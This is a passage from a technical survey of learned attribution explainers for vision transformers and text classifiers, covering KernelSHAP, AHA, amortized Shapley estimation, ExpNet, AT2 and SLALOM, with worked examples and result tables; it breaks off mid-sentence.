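Across ten tasks, average accuracy fell only from 0.890 to 0.886. The rank correlation between the model's scores and KernelSHAP's rose from −0.145 to 0.200, compared with 0.242 for models trained on explanations for each task. Yoshikawa and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing patches and tracking the edited model's own output, using four measures on each of ten tasks. The model's scores matched or beat KernelSHAP with 500 samples in 36 of the 40 comparisons and beat random scores in all 40. KernelSHAP is not a very strong baseline at this sample size. On the original classifiers, two separate runs with 500 samples shared only 21% of the patches that appeared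 in either run's top ten.

As a control, Yoshikawa and colleagues repeated the training with explanations assigned to the wrong images. The resulting vector still achieved 96% of the improvement in rank correlation, but only 57% in finding the most important patch. Much of the benefit therefore comes from a general scoring pattern that doesn't depend on the correct explanation for each image.

However, the scores do depend on the task. In another experiment, researchers pasted a handwritten digit and a piece of clothing into the same picture and added the same vector to a digit classifier and a clothing classifier. For the digit classifier, 57% of the top patches were on the digit, compared with 15% expected by chance. For the clothing classifier, 92% were on the clothing, compared with 22% expected by chance.

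Creating the vector took about 100 hours on one graphics card, 91 of which were spent computing KernelSHAP scores for ImageNet. The Shapley regression loss avoids this step. Yoshikawa and colleagues estimate that the vector saves time over KernelSHAP only after about 1.4 million explanations, though these can be spread over any number of tasks. Adding the vector also changes the classifier, so the scores explain the edited model, not the original. If a deployed model has to stay unchanged, they recommend a method such as KernelSHAP.

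## AHA: training an explainer on the deletion and insertion tests

Covert and colleagues trained ViT Shapley to estimate Shapley values and then evaluated it with the deletion and insertion tests. Schinagl and colleagues' method, Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA), instead trains an explainer to do as well as possible on those two tests. AHA also gives every pixel a score, while most methods for vision transformers give one score per patch.

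*Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers* (Walker, Jha and Ewetz, 2025) had already optimized attributions directly for the tests, with a separate search for each image. Its method, MDA, starts from a blurred picture and repeatedly restores the patch that raises the class probability most, until the probability reaches 90% of its original value. MDA ranks these patches highest. To rank the rest, it starts from a black picture and repeatedly adds the patch that leaves the probability lowest, placing the least important patches at the bottom. MDA takes about 13 seconds per image on ViT-B/16, a mid-sized ViT with 16-pixel patches. AHA does its optimization during training instead.

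### A score for every pixel

AHA's explainer consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder is DINOv3 ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer that Meta trained on unlabeled images. AHA trains only the decoder, which takes patch features from four depths of the encoder, combines them with a learned vector for the class, and enlarges the result to the size of the input image. The class vector lets one explainer produce different maps for "cat" and "dog".

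A patch-level map of a 224 × 224 image stretches 196 scores over 50,176 pixels. If a bird's leg crosses a patch of sky, the leg and the sky get the same score. AHA can score them separately, so its maps follow the edges of objects more closely. *DAVE* (2026) gets finer maps without a learned decoder. It works from the input gradient, keeping the part that describes how the model transforms the input and discarding the part that describes how this transformation varies.

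### Making a ranking trainable

Because deletion and insertion use only the ranking, a small change in one score usually leaves the result as it was, so the gradient is zero. When two parts do swap places, the result jumps. AHA therefore replaces sorting with a smooth approximation. One training step works as follows:

1. The explainer produces a map for a training image and a class. AHA lays a grid over the map, with a random offset and between 7 × 7 and 28 × 28 cells, and averages the scores in each cell.
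2. It converts these averages into a soft permutation, a matrix that spreads each region over several ranks.
3. From this matrix it builds soft masks for the top $k$ regions, using 16 values of $k$.
4. It uses each mask to blend the image with a reference picture, such as a black or blurred one. For deletion, the top regions fade out. For insertion, they fade in.
5. The frozen target model classifies the blended images. Averaging its probabilities for the class gives a soft deletion score and a soft insertion score.
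6. The loss is deletion minus insertion, plus a small penalty for isolated peaks in the map. Its gradient runs back through the target model, the masks and the soft permutation to the decoder.

The second step uses a technique called Gumbel-Sinkhorn. For $K$ regions with average scores $a_1, \dots, a_K$, it sets up evenly spaced target positions, one for each rank, and measures how well each region fits each position:

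$$p_j = \frac{K - j + 1}{K}, \qquad L_{ij} = -(a_i - p_j)^2$$

It adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution, so that training tries out different orders, and divides by a temperature $\tau$. It then takes the exponential of every entry and alternately rescales the rows and the columns until both sum to about 1. In the resulting matrix $P$, the entry $P_{ij}$ is the degree to which region $i$ holds rank $j$. The soft mask for the top $k$ adds up the first $k$ ranks:

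$$m_i^{(k)} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_{ij}$$

Take three regions A, B and C with scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5. The target positions are 1, 0.67 and 0.33. Without noise and with $\tau = 0.1$, the exponentials and the rescaled matrix are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.90 & 0.58 & 0.04 \\ 0.03 & 0.49 & 0.96 \\ 0.08 & 0.76 & 0.76 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.80 & 0.18 & 0.01 \\ 0.06 & 0.35 & 0.59 \\ 0.14 & 0.46 & 0.40 \end{pmatrix}$$

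The rows are regions and the columns are ranks. A is clearly first, but B and C have similar scores, so they share the other two ranks. The mask for the top two regions is 0.99 for A, 0.41 for B and 0.60 for C. In the deletion test, A disappears almost completely, while B and C each fade by about half. Ordinary sorting would remove A and C and leave B untouched.

Now suppose the target model responds only to C. Its output is 0.9 when C is fully visible and falls in proportion as C fades. The real deletion test removes A, C and B in turn, and the outputs of 0.9, 0 and 0 average 0.30. Raising C's score from 0.5 to 0.6 doesn't change the order, so the average stays at 0.30. But the soft deletion score falls from 0.38 to 0.33, so the gradient favors a higher score for C. Once C's score passes A's, the real deletion score drops to 0.

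The soft permutation also favors clear differences between scores. Expanding $L_{ij}$ gives $-a_i^2 + 2a_ip_j - p_j^2$. Rescaling the rows and columns cancels the first and last terms, leaving $2a_ip_j/\tau$, so doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving the temperature. The explainer can therefore sharpen its masks by spreading its scores further apart. This may be why the temperature made little difference. Insertion minus deletion stayed between 0.703 and 0.715 for temperatures between 0.5 and 2.0.

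Ranking regions keeps the computation manageable, since a matrix for all 50,176 pixels would have 2.5 billion entries, and makes it harder for the explainer to exploit weaknesses of the target model. In *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, Englebert, Stassin and colleagues (2023) deleted single pixels from a photograph of a bird in the order given by Integrated Gradients. The classifier's output fell quickly, but the bird was still easy to recognize because the deleted pixels were scattered across the picture. AHA's grids and its penalty for isolated peaks discourage such patterns. Varying the grid also helps a little. Insertion minus deletion was 0.715 with random grids, 0.710 with a fixed 28 × 28 grid and 0.671 with a fixed 7 × 7 grid.

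After training, AHA needs only one pass through the explainer to produce a map for an image. If quality matters more than speed, users can refine the map by training the decoder for a few more steps on that image. Refinement uses the same loss without the random noise, and a final pass produces the new map. Each step runs masked images through the target model and sends gradients back, so three steps take about half a second.

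### Results on ImageNet

Schinagl and colleagues tested AHA on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Its strongest competitor was Transformer Input Sampling (TIS), by Englebert and colleagues. TIS works like RISE, but it removes tokens instead of painting over pixels and derives its 1,024 masks from the model's internal activations. Each mask keeps half of the patch tokens. The table gives results for the class that ViT-B/16 predicted, averaged over black, gray and blurred reference pictures.

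| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.014 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.25 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.6 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.17 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.55 |

With a single pass, AHA is slightly better than TIS on deletion and clearly worse on insertion, but about 70 times faster. With three refinement steps, it leads on both tests and still takes less than half as long as TIS.

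AHA does not score best on every model and test. On ViT-B/32, which has larger patches, refined AHA scored 0.608 on insertion and TIS 0.609. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, Grad-CAM scored 0.627 on insertion against AHA's 0.608, though AHA was far ahead on deletion. TIS also did best on ViT-B/16 when the test multiplied the picture by the attribution map, which darkens regions with low scores. The model's confidence fell least for TIS, by an average of 11.2%, compared with 12.5% for refined AHA and 15.9% for single-pass AHA. A map that is bright nearly everywhere can easily do well on this last test, so the test is not enough on its own to rank methods.

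The Integrated Gradients entry probably differs from the method introduced earlier. Walker and colleagues use a version that averages attention gradients and gives one score per patch, and one of AHA's smaller comparisons repeats their figures for it. When Englebert and colleagues ran the pixel version on a ViT with a black reference picture, it scored 0.06 on deletion, better than TIS's 0.10, but only 0.16 on insertion, worse than TIS's 0.50. A pixel version might therefore also beat AHA on deletion, for the same reason that it left the bird visible.

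Training the explainer took about 4.5 hours on four graphics cards. Including this training time, single-pass AHA takes less total time than TIS after about 14,000 images and less than MDA after about 1,200. Adding up the time on all four cards raises the TIS threshold to roughly 56,000 images. Like ViT Shapley, AHA needs a new explainer for each target model, and training requires suitable images and access to the model's gradients.

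### Scoring a method on its own training goal

The objection that the tests favor ViT Shapley applies even more to AHA, which was trained on the deletion and insertion tests themselves. Walker and colleagues argue that if researchers judge attributions by these tests, they might as well use the tests to produce the attributions. That is reasonable as long as the tests measure what we care about. But optimizing for a test also exploits its flaws, and a good score then no longer shows that the attribution is faithful. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which presents a method mainly for language models, raises the same issue. It reports a good score for a photograph of a dog and a cat on the curve that the method optimizes, and concludes that this "merely validates that our algorithm transfers to Vision Transformers".

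AHA's single-pass results are at least measured on images that the explainer had not seen in training. This defense is weaker for the refined results, because refinement optimizes nearly the same quantity that the tests measure, on the test image itself.

Schinagl and colleagues therefore ran three further checks with single-pass AHA. The first, magnitude-aligned scoring (MAS), accounts for the sizes of the scores. If the first pixels inserted bring the class probability to 0.8 but hold only 30% of the total attribution, MAS applies a penalty of 0.5 at that step. The second, ROAD, fills removed regions with a noisy blend of their surroundings, so the shape of the hole reveals less about the object. The third compares the maps with hand-drawn object outlines. Higher is better in every column. The MAS and ROAD figures are differences between the two orders or directions of the test.

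| Method | MAS, ViT-B/16 | ROAD, ViT-B/16 | Overlap with outlines, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.230 | 0.543 | 0.586 |
| MDA | 0.497 | 0.498 | 0.702 |
| AHA | 0.471 | 0.555 | 0.667 |

AHA narrowly did best on ROAD and came close to MDA on MAS, although MDA sets the sizes of its scores specifically for MAS. These results make it unlikely that AHA merely exploits one way of painting over pixels. But they are not independent of the deletion and insertion results, because MAS and ROAD also remove parts of the image in order of their scores and track the same classifier's output. The outline test removes nothing, but it measures plausibility.

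Another check tests whether a mask can produce the prediction by itself. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), attributions optimized without constraints made the classifier DeiT-Small recognize the target class in an entirely black input 99.5% of the time. With the paper's constraint, the rate fell to 0.1%. These attributions came from a different optimizer, so the figures don't carry over to AHA, whose coarse grids limit the patterns a mask can form. But they show that direct optimization can produce attributions that have little to do with the evidence in the image.

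### The model's evidence or the object's outline

A learned explainer can also do well by recognizing the object itself. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports an extreme case in L2X, which trains an explainer together with a new classifier. The explainer selects a few pixels, and the classifier predicts the label from those alone. On handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy with a single pixel per image. The explainer had recognized the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position, and the classifier had learned to decode it. A separate classifier trained on randomly masked digits got only 11.4% right from the same pixels, barely better than guessing.

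AHA can't set up such a code, because its target model is fixed and isn't trained to decode one. But Jethani and colleagues point out that a fixed model may respond unreliably to masked images. ViT Shapley avoids this problem by explaining a fine-tuned copy of the classifier, while AHA explains the original and so depends on its responses to masked images.

The frozen encoder is also a concern because DINOv3's features already contain a lot of information about where objects are. In a photo of a dog, the explainer can score well by outlining the dog, since most of a classifier's evidence for "dog" is usually there. The shape of the cutout might itself raise the insertion score. After training, the explainer receives only the image and the class, so its single-pass map can't respond to anything unusual that the target model does with that image.

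Schinagl and colleagues tested transfer by using the explainer trained for ViT-B/32 to explain ViT-B/16, and vice versa. The figures are the insertion score minus the deletion score on correctly classified images.

| Method | Explaining ViT-B/16: own map | Explaining ViT-B/16: map made for ViT-B/32 | Explaining ViT-B/32: own map | Explaining ViT-B/32: map made for ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
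| MDA | 0.624 | 0.473 | 0.708 | 0.612 |
| AHA | 0.715 | 0.650 | 0.723 | 0.683 |

AHA lost 9% in one direction and 6% in the other, while MDA lost 24% and 14%. Three refinement steps on the new model more than made up for AHA's loss. Schinagl and colleagues see this as an advantage, because related models tend to rely on similar evidence and an existing explainer is a good starting point for a new one. But the explainer for ViT-B/32, which had never trained on ViT-B/16, still scored higher there than MDA, which had searched ViT-B/16 patch by patch, so a high score on these tests is possible with little information about the particular model. The drop of 6 to 9% suggests that AHA learns something specific to its target, but most of its score comes from what the two models share, which may largely be the location of the object.

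Separating the two explanations requires a model that relies on something other than the object. Schinagl and colleagues built one by fine-tuning ViT-B/16 with a small white circle added to every training image of sunglasses. The model then correctly classified all sunglasses images that had the circle. They applied the old explainer to it, which had been trained on the original model and never on images with the circle. The single-pass map highlighted the usual features of the class, but over up to five refinement steps, the attribution moved to the circle.

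This is the best evidence that refined maps follow the target model, although it consists of example images without a success rate. It also shows that an unrefined map can miss a shortcut if the model has changed since the explainer was trained. No one has tested whether an explainer trained on the altered model from the start would find the circle in a single pass.

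## Learned explainers for text: Shapley scores and human rationales

ViT Shapley and AHA learn from the target model's outputs for partly hidden images. A text explainer can instead learn to reproduce scores that researchers have prepared for every token in a set of training texts. These scores can be Shapley values estimated from the target model, or they can come from rationales, which are the words people marked as justifying a label.

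### Tokens, words and gaps

To compute Shapley values for a sentence, we first have to choose its parts. Word pieces are awkward because removing the first piece of "unremarkable" leaves "remarkable". Whole words avoid this, but a word's Shapley value isn't always the sum of its pieces' values, and a word can gain credit just because the tokenizer split it. Suppose a model outputs 1 if two words are both complete and 0 otherwise, and the tokenizer splits one of them in two. Each of the three pieces has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the split word gets 2/3. If we use whole words instead, each gets 1/2.

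BERT also adds tokens that belong to no word: the class token, separators that mark where a text ends, and padding that brings a batch of texts to equal length. The prediction comes from the class token, so we would learn nothing about the text by removing it. If we keep the class token and separators in every coalition, the empty coalition is a text with no words, and the attributions explain the difference between the model's output for the full text and its output for the empty one.

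There are several ways to remove a word. Deleting it shifts every later word and can reverse the meaning while leaving a fluent sentence, as when "not" is deleted from "the film was not good". Replacing it with a neutral token keeps the positions but produces a text unlike the classifier's training texts. Attention masking, as in ViT Shapley, also keeps the positions but adds no replacement token. Each method gives different outputs for the coalitions and so different Shapley values, which means the scores of an explainer trained on those values also depend on the method.

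### Imitating Shapley estimates

In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) explained two BERT classifiers. One labels Yelp reviews as positive or negative, and the other decides whether one sentence follows from another (the MNLI task). They replaced removed tokens with the padding token and used the original classifiers rather than copies fine-tuned on incomplete texts.

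They first ran standard estimators five times on the same 500 texts per task, changing only the random seed. The table shows how well the runs agreed on Yelp.

| Estimator | Rank correlation between runs | Shared tokens among the top five | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 coalitions | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 coalitions | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 coalitions | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 |
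| 25 random orders | 0.84 | 3.4 | 184 |

The last method adds the tokens one at a time in 25 random orders and averages each token's effect. For a text of 100 tokens, this takes about 2,500 runs of the classifier. With KernelSHAP at 200 coalitions, two runs typically share only one of their top five tokens. Yang and colleagues attribute this instability to short phrases that can decide the label but that a small sample of coalitions may miss. KernelSHAP has another problem when a review has more tokens than there are coalitions. The regression then has fewer equations than unknowns, so many sets of scores fit equally well.

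They therefore used the 25-order estimates as training labels, for 25,000 reviews and 9,815 sentence pairs, and set aside a fifth of them for validation and testing. The explainer is a BERT encoder followed by one linear layer, which it applies to every token:

$$\hat\phi_i = w \cdot e_i + b, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \bigl(\hat\phi_i - \phi_i\bigr)^2$$

Here $e_i$ is the encoder's final vector for token $i$, $L$ is the number of tokens, and $\phi_i$ is the estimated Shapley value for the classifier's predicted class. All tokens share $w$ and $b$, but $e_i$ depends on the whole text, so "bad" can get a different score after "not".

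#### Why the labels should be stable

A network trained with squared error learns the average of the labels it sees for similar inputs. If a word's true score is 0.5 and its labels are 0.1 and 0.9, the average is right, but the network needs many examples to find it. If the labels average 0.3, more examples won't help. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, express this as a formula. For labels $\tilde\phi$ that are right on average,

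$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi - \tilde\phi\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2 + \text{variance of the labels}$$

The explainer can't change the last term, so minimizing the left side also minimizes its true error. Noise in the labels only slows training, but a systematic error in them makes the explainer learn the wrong scores.

On ImageNette, Covert and colleagues trained an explainer on KernelSHAP labels computed from 512 coalitions per image, and its scores were much more accurate than those labels. With somewhat better labels, it matched KernelSHAP at 10,000 to 40,000 coalitions. Labels therefore don't need to be stable if there are enough examples. But labels from an estimator with a known systematic error gave poor results, and KernelSHAP's estimates are only free of systematic error when the number of coalitions is large. This is a reason to avoid KernelSHAP labels computed from few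 coalitions for long texts. Estimates from random orders are correct on average however few orders are used, so fewer orders on more texts might work as well, though Covert and colleagues did not test this on text.

#### Accuracy and cost

The next table gives the rank correlation with the 25-order estimates on test texts. The first row compares two runs of that estimator and shows how noisy the reference is.

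| Method | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 25 random orders, another run | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 3 random orders | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 2 random orders | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 coalitions | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 coalitions | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| FastSHAP | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Learned explainer | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Learned explainer plus 2 random orders | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The explainer is about as accurate as estimates from three random orders on Yelp and two on MNLI. It takes less than 50 milliseconds per text and is roughly 60 times faster on Yelp than KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions. An explainer trained on Yelp also worked fairly well on movie reviews, with a correlation of 0.50.

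The poor FastSHAP result is only weak evidence against its Shapley regression loss. Yang and colleagues had to fit two language models in memory, so they could train on only one text at a time, with 32 coalitions, and training was unstable. On images, Covert and colleagues found that FastSHAP and training on noisy labels were about equally accurate for the same amount of computation.

About 5,000 labeled reviews were enough for good performance, but preparing the labels takes around 255 hours on one graphics card, at 184 seconds per review. In that time, KernelSHAP with 2,000 coalitions could explain about 27,500 reviews. A trained explainer always gives the same scores for the same text, but those scores still depend on the random seed used in training. Scores from two explainers trained on the same data with different seeds had a correlation of only 0.76 on Yelp and 0.77 on MNLI.

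Yang and colleagues also ran a removal test, masking the top 1% to 20% of tokens and measuring the classifier's accuracy. Masking the explainer's top tokens lowered accuracy more than masking those chosen by KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions, but less than masking those chosen by KernelSHAP with 2,000. This is direct but modest evidence that the explainer is faithful to the classifier.

### Correcting the explainer where it fails

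An average correlation of 0.61 leaves room for some very poor explanations. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, show a lukewarm pizza review that a classifier labeled negative. Their learned explainer missed the phrase "not amazing" and wrongly highlighted "Better than". Their method tries to detect such cases and spend more computation on them:

1. Estimate how wrong the explainer is likely to be on each input. One option is to train 20 explainers with different seeds and measure how much their scores vary. The other is to train a small network to predict the explainer's squared error.
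2. Choose the share of inputs that will keep the fast scores, and set a threshold on the estimated error accordingly.
3. For the remaining inputs, compute a costlier estimate, such as 12 random orders, and mix it with the explainer's scores.

The third step keeps the explainer's scores because they may still contain useful information. With $A$ for these scores and $M$ for the costlier estimate, the result is $\lambda A + (1 - \lambda) M$. The method chooses $\lambda$ separately for each group of inputs with similar estimated error, using a further estimate $M'$ as a reference:

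$$\lambda = \frac{\sum \langle M - M',\, M - A \rangle}{\sum \|A - M\|^2}$$

The sums run over a set of calibration inputs. Suppose the explainer's errors have a variance of 0.04, those of the more compute-intensive estimate have a variance of 0.01, and all errors are independent. Then $\lambda$ is about 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2. The mixture's error variance is 0.2² × 0.04 + 0.8² × 0.01 = 0.008, which is lower than that of either estimate alone.

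They tested the method on Yelp reviews, Toxigen (a set of toxic and harmless texts) and two tabular datasets, with 4,000 examples from each. The text explainer was a linear regression on a language model's token vectors. The table below shows the squared error of the fast scores for all test inputs and for the half that the method rated safest.

| Dataset | All inputs | Safest half |
|---|---|---|
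| Adult (table, 12 columns) | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| News (table, 58 columns) | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Yelp | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Toxigen | 0.032 | 0.007 |

The detector finds many of the bad explanations, though it helps less on News. On Yelp, correcting the 20% of reviews with the highest estimated error raised the average rank correlation from 0.2 to above 0.3. Mixing the explainer's scores with the more compute-intensive estimate was safer than using that estimate alone. On News and Toxigen, the estimate was less accurate than the explainer, so switching to it made the scores worse, while mixing improved them. In a removal test on Yelp, correcting 60% of the reviews brought the results close to those of the high-quality reference for the top 30% of tokens.

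The correction gives up much of the explainer's speed. Twelve random orders for a 100-token text take about 1,200 runs, so correcting one text in five averages 240 runs per text. The detector can also miss errors, because twenty explainers trained on the same labels can all make the same mistake. Squared error is an imperfect guide to the ranking, because Monteiro Paes and colleagues found inputs with large squared error whose tokens were still in nearly the right order.

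### ExpNet: imitating human marks

Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, trained an explainer called ExpNet to predict which words people would mark. It uses the last attention layer of a BERT classifier, which has 12 heads. For each token $j$, it takes the attention from the class token to $j$ and from $j$ to the class token in every head:

$$f_j = \bigl[A^{(1)}_{\mathrm{CLS},j}, \dots, A^{(12)}_{\mathrm{CLS},j},\; A^{(1)}_{j,\mathrm{CLS}}, \dots, A^{(12)}_{j,\mathrm{CLS}}\bigr]$$

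A network with one hidden layer of 16 units turns these 24 numbers into a probability that the token is important. It has only 417 parameters and doesn't take the word itself as input. In training, if people marked a word, all its pieces count as marked. In the evaluation, a word gets the highest score among its pieces. These scores suit a yes-or-no judgment, but they don't add up to the model's output.

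Most words are unmarked, so a network could do well by marking almost nothing. Mihaila therefore used focal loss, which reduces the weight of tokens that the network already classifies confidently. It multiplies the usual loss by $(1 - p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. This factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.01 at $p = 0.9$.

The three tasks were detecting sentiment in movie reviews (SST-2), grammatical errors (CoLA), and hateful or offensive posts (HateXplain). In each experiment, ExpNet was trained on two tasks and tested on the third, so every result measures transfer to a new task. The thirteen baselines were random marking, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, raw attention, rollout, two versions of LRP, GenAtt and a variant of it, Grad-CAM and a simpler version, and AttCAT, which combines attention with gradients. The table gives F1 scores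 for agreement with the marked words, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 ± 0.024 | 0.468 ± 0.079 | 0.473 ± 0.007 |
| Best baseline other than random | 0.350 ± 0.030 (GenAtt) | 0.356 ± 0.056 (Grad-CAM) | 0.396 ± 0.008 (Grad-CAM) |
| Random marking | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Gain stated in the conclusion | 13.9% | 24.8% | 19.4% |

The HateXplain gain is the most convincing, since the confidence intervals on the other two tasks overlap. The CoLA gain is doubtful because the F1 scores imply a 31% gain over Grad-CAM, a figure Mihaila also reports elsewhere in the paper, but only a 21% gain over random marking, the best of the thirteen baselines.

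The baselines did badly on CoLA because each had to mark a fixed number of top words, which was 15 and covered nearly every word in these short sentences. Only about 22% of the words they marked were correct. If 22% of all words are correct, random marking should score at most 0.36 on average. Its reported score is 0.387, which suggests that the CoLA scores were not all computed in the same way.

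ExpNet, by contrast, determines how many words to mark. On SST-2, it marked 2.3 times as many as the human rationales contain. ExpNet was best only on SST-2 when measured by how it ranked the words, which doesn't depend on how many are marked. Some gradient methods ranked the words slightly better on CoLA and HateXplain. Much of ExpNet's advantage may therefore come from a better cutoff.

A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced the training marks for SST-2 and CoLA. Mihaila states in one place that two people marked the test sentences independently, and in another that they checked the language model's marks on some of them. Three people marked each HateXplain post, but the ExpNet tested on HateXplain had trained only on the language model's marks. The transfer is more impressive because the explainer had seen neither the task nor large numbers of human marks.

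### What agreement with people can hide

These results measure plausibility. ExpNet has no removal test, and Mihaila argues against such tests for text because removing words creates unnatural inputs and a model may make up for a missing word by using others. Those problems are real, but agreement with people doesn't solve them. In the question-answering example at the start, Integrated Gradients revealed that a model was relying on the name "charles". An explainer trained on human marks would learn not to highlight that name, which would hide the flaw. ExpNet was also trained and evaluated only on correct predictions, so its results don't show how well it explains errors.

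Half of ExpNet's inputs cannot affect the target model's prediction, even though they come from that model. In the last layer, the attention from token $j$ to the class token changes only the final vector of token $j$, and the classifier uses only the final vector of the class token. On HateXplain, an explainer that used just these 12 features reached an F1 score of 0.503, higher than the full ExpNet's 0.473. An explainer can therefore match human marks well using attention weights that did not affect the prediction.

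Similar features can also learn from the target model's behavior. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, did this for language models that write answers from a given text. Their method, AT2, scores a token or sentence $s$ by a weighted sum over all layers and heads:

$$\phi_s = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, a_{lh}(s)$$

Here $a_{lh}(s)$ is the attention from head $h$ in layer $l$ to $s$, averaged over the words of the answer. To learn the weights $\theta_{lh}$, they hid random halves of the tokens with an attention mask and measured how the probability of the answer changed. This took 32 runs for each of 2,000 examples, or 64,000 in total.

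On three language models, AT2 predicted the effects of removal about as well as methods that need at least 32 runs for every new answer. Simply averaging the heads worked poorly on one of the models. Because AT2 trains on removal effects, it has the same advantage in removal tests as ViT Shapley. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues also put AT2 to practical use on questions that come with several passages, most of them irrelevant. They kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and had the model answer again. The answers improved more than when they chose the passages by average attention or by a separate regression with 32 runs per answer.

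## SLALOM: a simple model that matches how transformers combine tokens

AT2, LIME and KernelSHAP all give each token a single score, which is naturally read as part of a sum. Removing a word with a score of 0.5 should then lower the output by 0.5, and removing two such words should lower it by 1. Sarpong and Commey describe LIME, SHAP, LRP and Integrated Gradients as different ways of choosing the numbers in one additive formula. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024), Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues argue that this formula doesn't suit transformers. They prove that a simplified transformer can't compute a sum of token scores and propose a formula with two scores per token, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model (SLALOM).

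### Why repeating a word adds nothing

The theorem concerns text classifiers with two classes, such as positive and negative. The output $F$ is the log odds, which is the logarithm of the positive class's probability divided by the negative class's. Log odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of "positive", and log odds of 2 mean 88%. An additive model starts from an offset $b$ and adds a weight for each token, which may depend on the token's position:

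$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(t_i)$$

Leemann and colleagues prove that their transformer can't match such a model on every text up to a length limit of two or more tokens, unless the model ignores everything after the first token. Their transformer has softmax attention, residual connections and MLPs, with any number of layers and heads. It has no position information and treats a class token like any other token.

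The proof compares texts that repeat one word, such as "perfect" and "perfect perfect":

1. Without position information, all $k$ copies start as the same vector, so they have the same query, key and value $v$.
2. All attention scores are then equal, and the softmax gives each copy a weight of $1/k$.
3. The attention output is $k \times \frac{1}{k} v = v$, whatever $k$ is.
4. The residual connection and the MLP therefore also produce the same vector for every $k$. All copies are still identical, so the argument repeats in the next layer.

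The model gives the same output for one "perfect" as for ten. An additive model can reproduce this only if every "perfect" after the first has a weight of zero.

A real four-layer BERT model, which does have position information, behaved similarly. Its log odds were 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect", −2.6 for "worst" and −2.5 for "worst worst". To fit these outputs, an additive model must give "perfect" a weight of 0 in the second position, so it predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect". BERT's output was 0.0, about the average of the two words' log odds.

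### A value and an importance for each token

SLALOM computes such an average. Each token $t$ has a value $v(t)$, which is the output when the token stands alone, and an importance $s(t)$, which determines its weight among other tokens:

$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

Adding the same number to every importance changes nothing, so Leemann and colleagues fix their sum.

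Suppose word A has value 2 and importance 0, and word B has value −1 and importance ln 3. B then counts three times as much as A. For "A B", the output is (1 × 2 + 3 × (−1)) / 4 = −0.25. The table compares SLALOM with an additive model that gives the words weights of 2 and −1.

| Text | SLALOM | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| A A | 2 | 4 |
| A B | −0.25 | 1 |
| A A B | 0.2 | 3 |

Adding a second A to a sequence that contains only A changes nothing, but adding it to one that also contains B shifts the average. The two scores also distinguish cases that a single score would merge. In one movie review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so it was favorable on its own but had little effect in a sentence.

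A transformer with one attention head can compute SLALOM exactly if its token vectors contain $v$ and $s$ and its attention scores equal $s$ regardless of which token receives the information. In real attention, the weights also depend on the receiving token, so SLALOM is a simplified transformer.

Because SLALOM takes a weighted average of its words' values, it can't represent a phrase whose meaning differs from that of all its words. In the earlier "not bad" example, the outputs were −0.2 for "not", −0.8 for "bad" and 0.4 for the full phrase, but a weighted average of −0.2 and −0.8 can't be positive. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

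### Fitting the two scores

If a model followed SLALOM exactly, a few runs would reveal all its scores. Running A and B alone gives their values, 2 and −1. The output for "A B" then gives A's share of the weight:

$$\alpha_A = \frac{F(AB) - F(B)}{F(A) - F(B)} = \frac{-0.25 + 1}{2 + 1} = 0.25$$

B's share is three times as large, so its importance is higher by ln 3. For $m$ different tokens, this takes $2m - 1$ runs. The procedure is numerically unstable, so Leemann and colleagues use many samples instead, in one of two ways:

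- **SLALOM-eff** runs the target model on random pairs of tokens from the text, 5,000 by default. It then adjusts all values and importances by gradient descent to reduce the squared error. Pairs are very short, which makes the runs fast.
- **SLALOM-fidel** deletes up to five random tokens from the full text. It alternates between two steps, fitting the values while it holds the importances fixed and then the reverse.

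Both versions assign one pair of scores to each distinct token, so a word that occurs twice gets the same scores in both places. SLALOM-eff also learns only from two-token fragments, which are very different from the texts it explains.

To rank the tokens, we need to combine the two scores. In SLALOM, removing token $i$ lowers the output by

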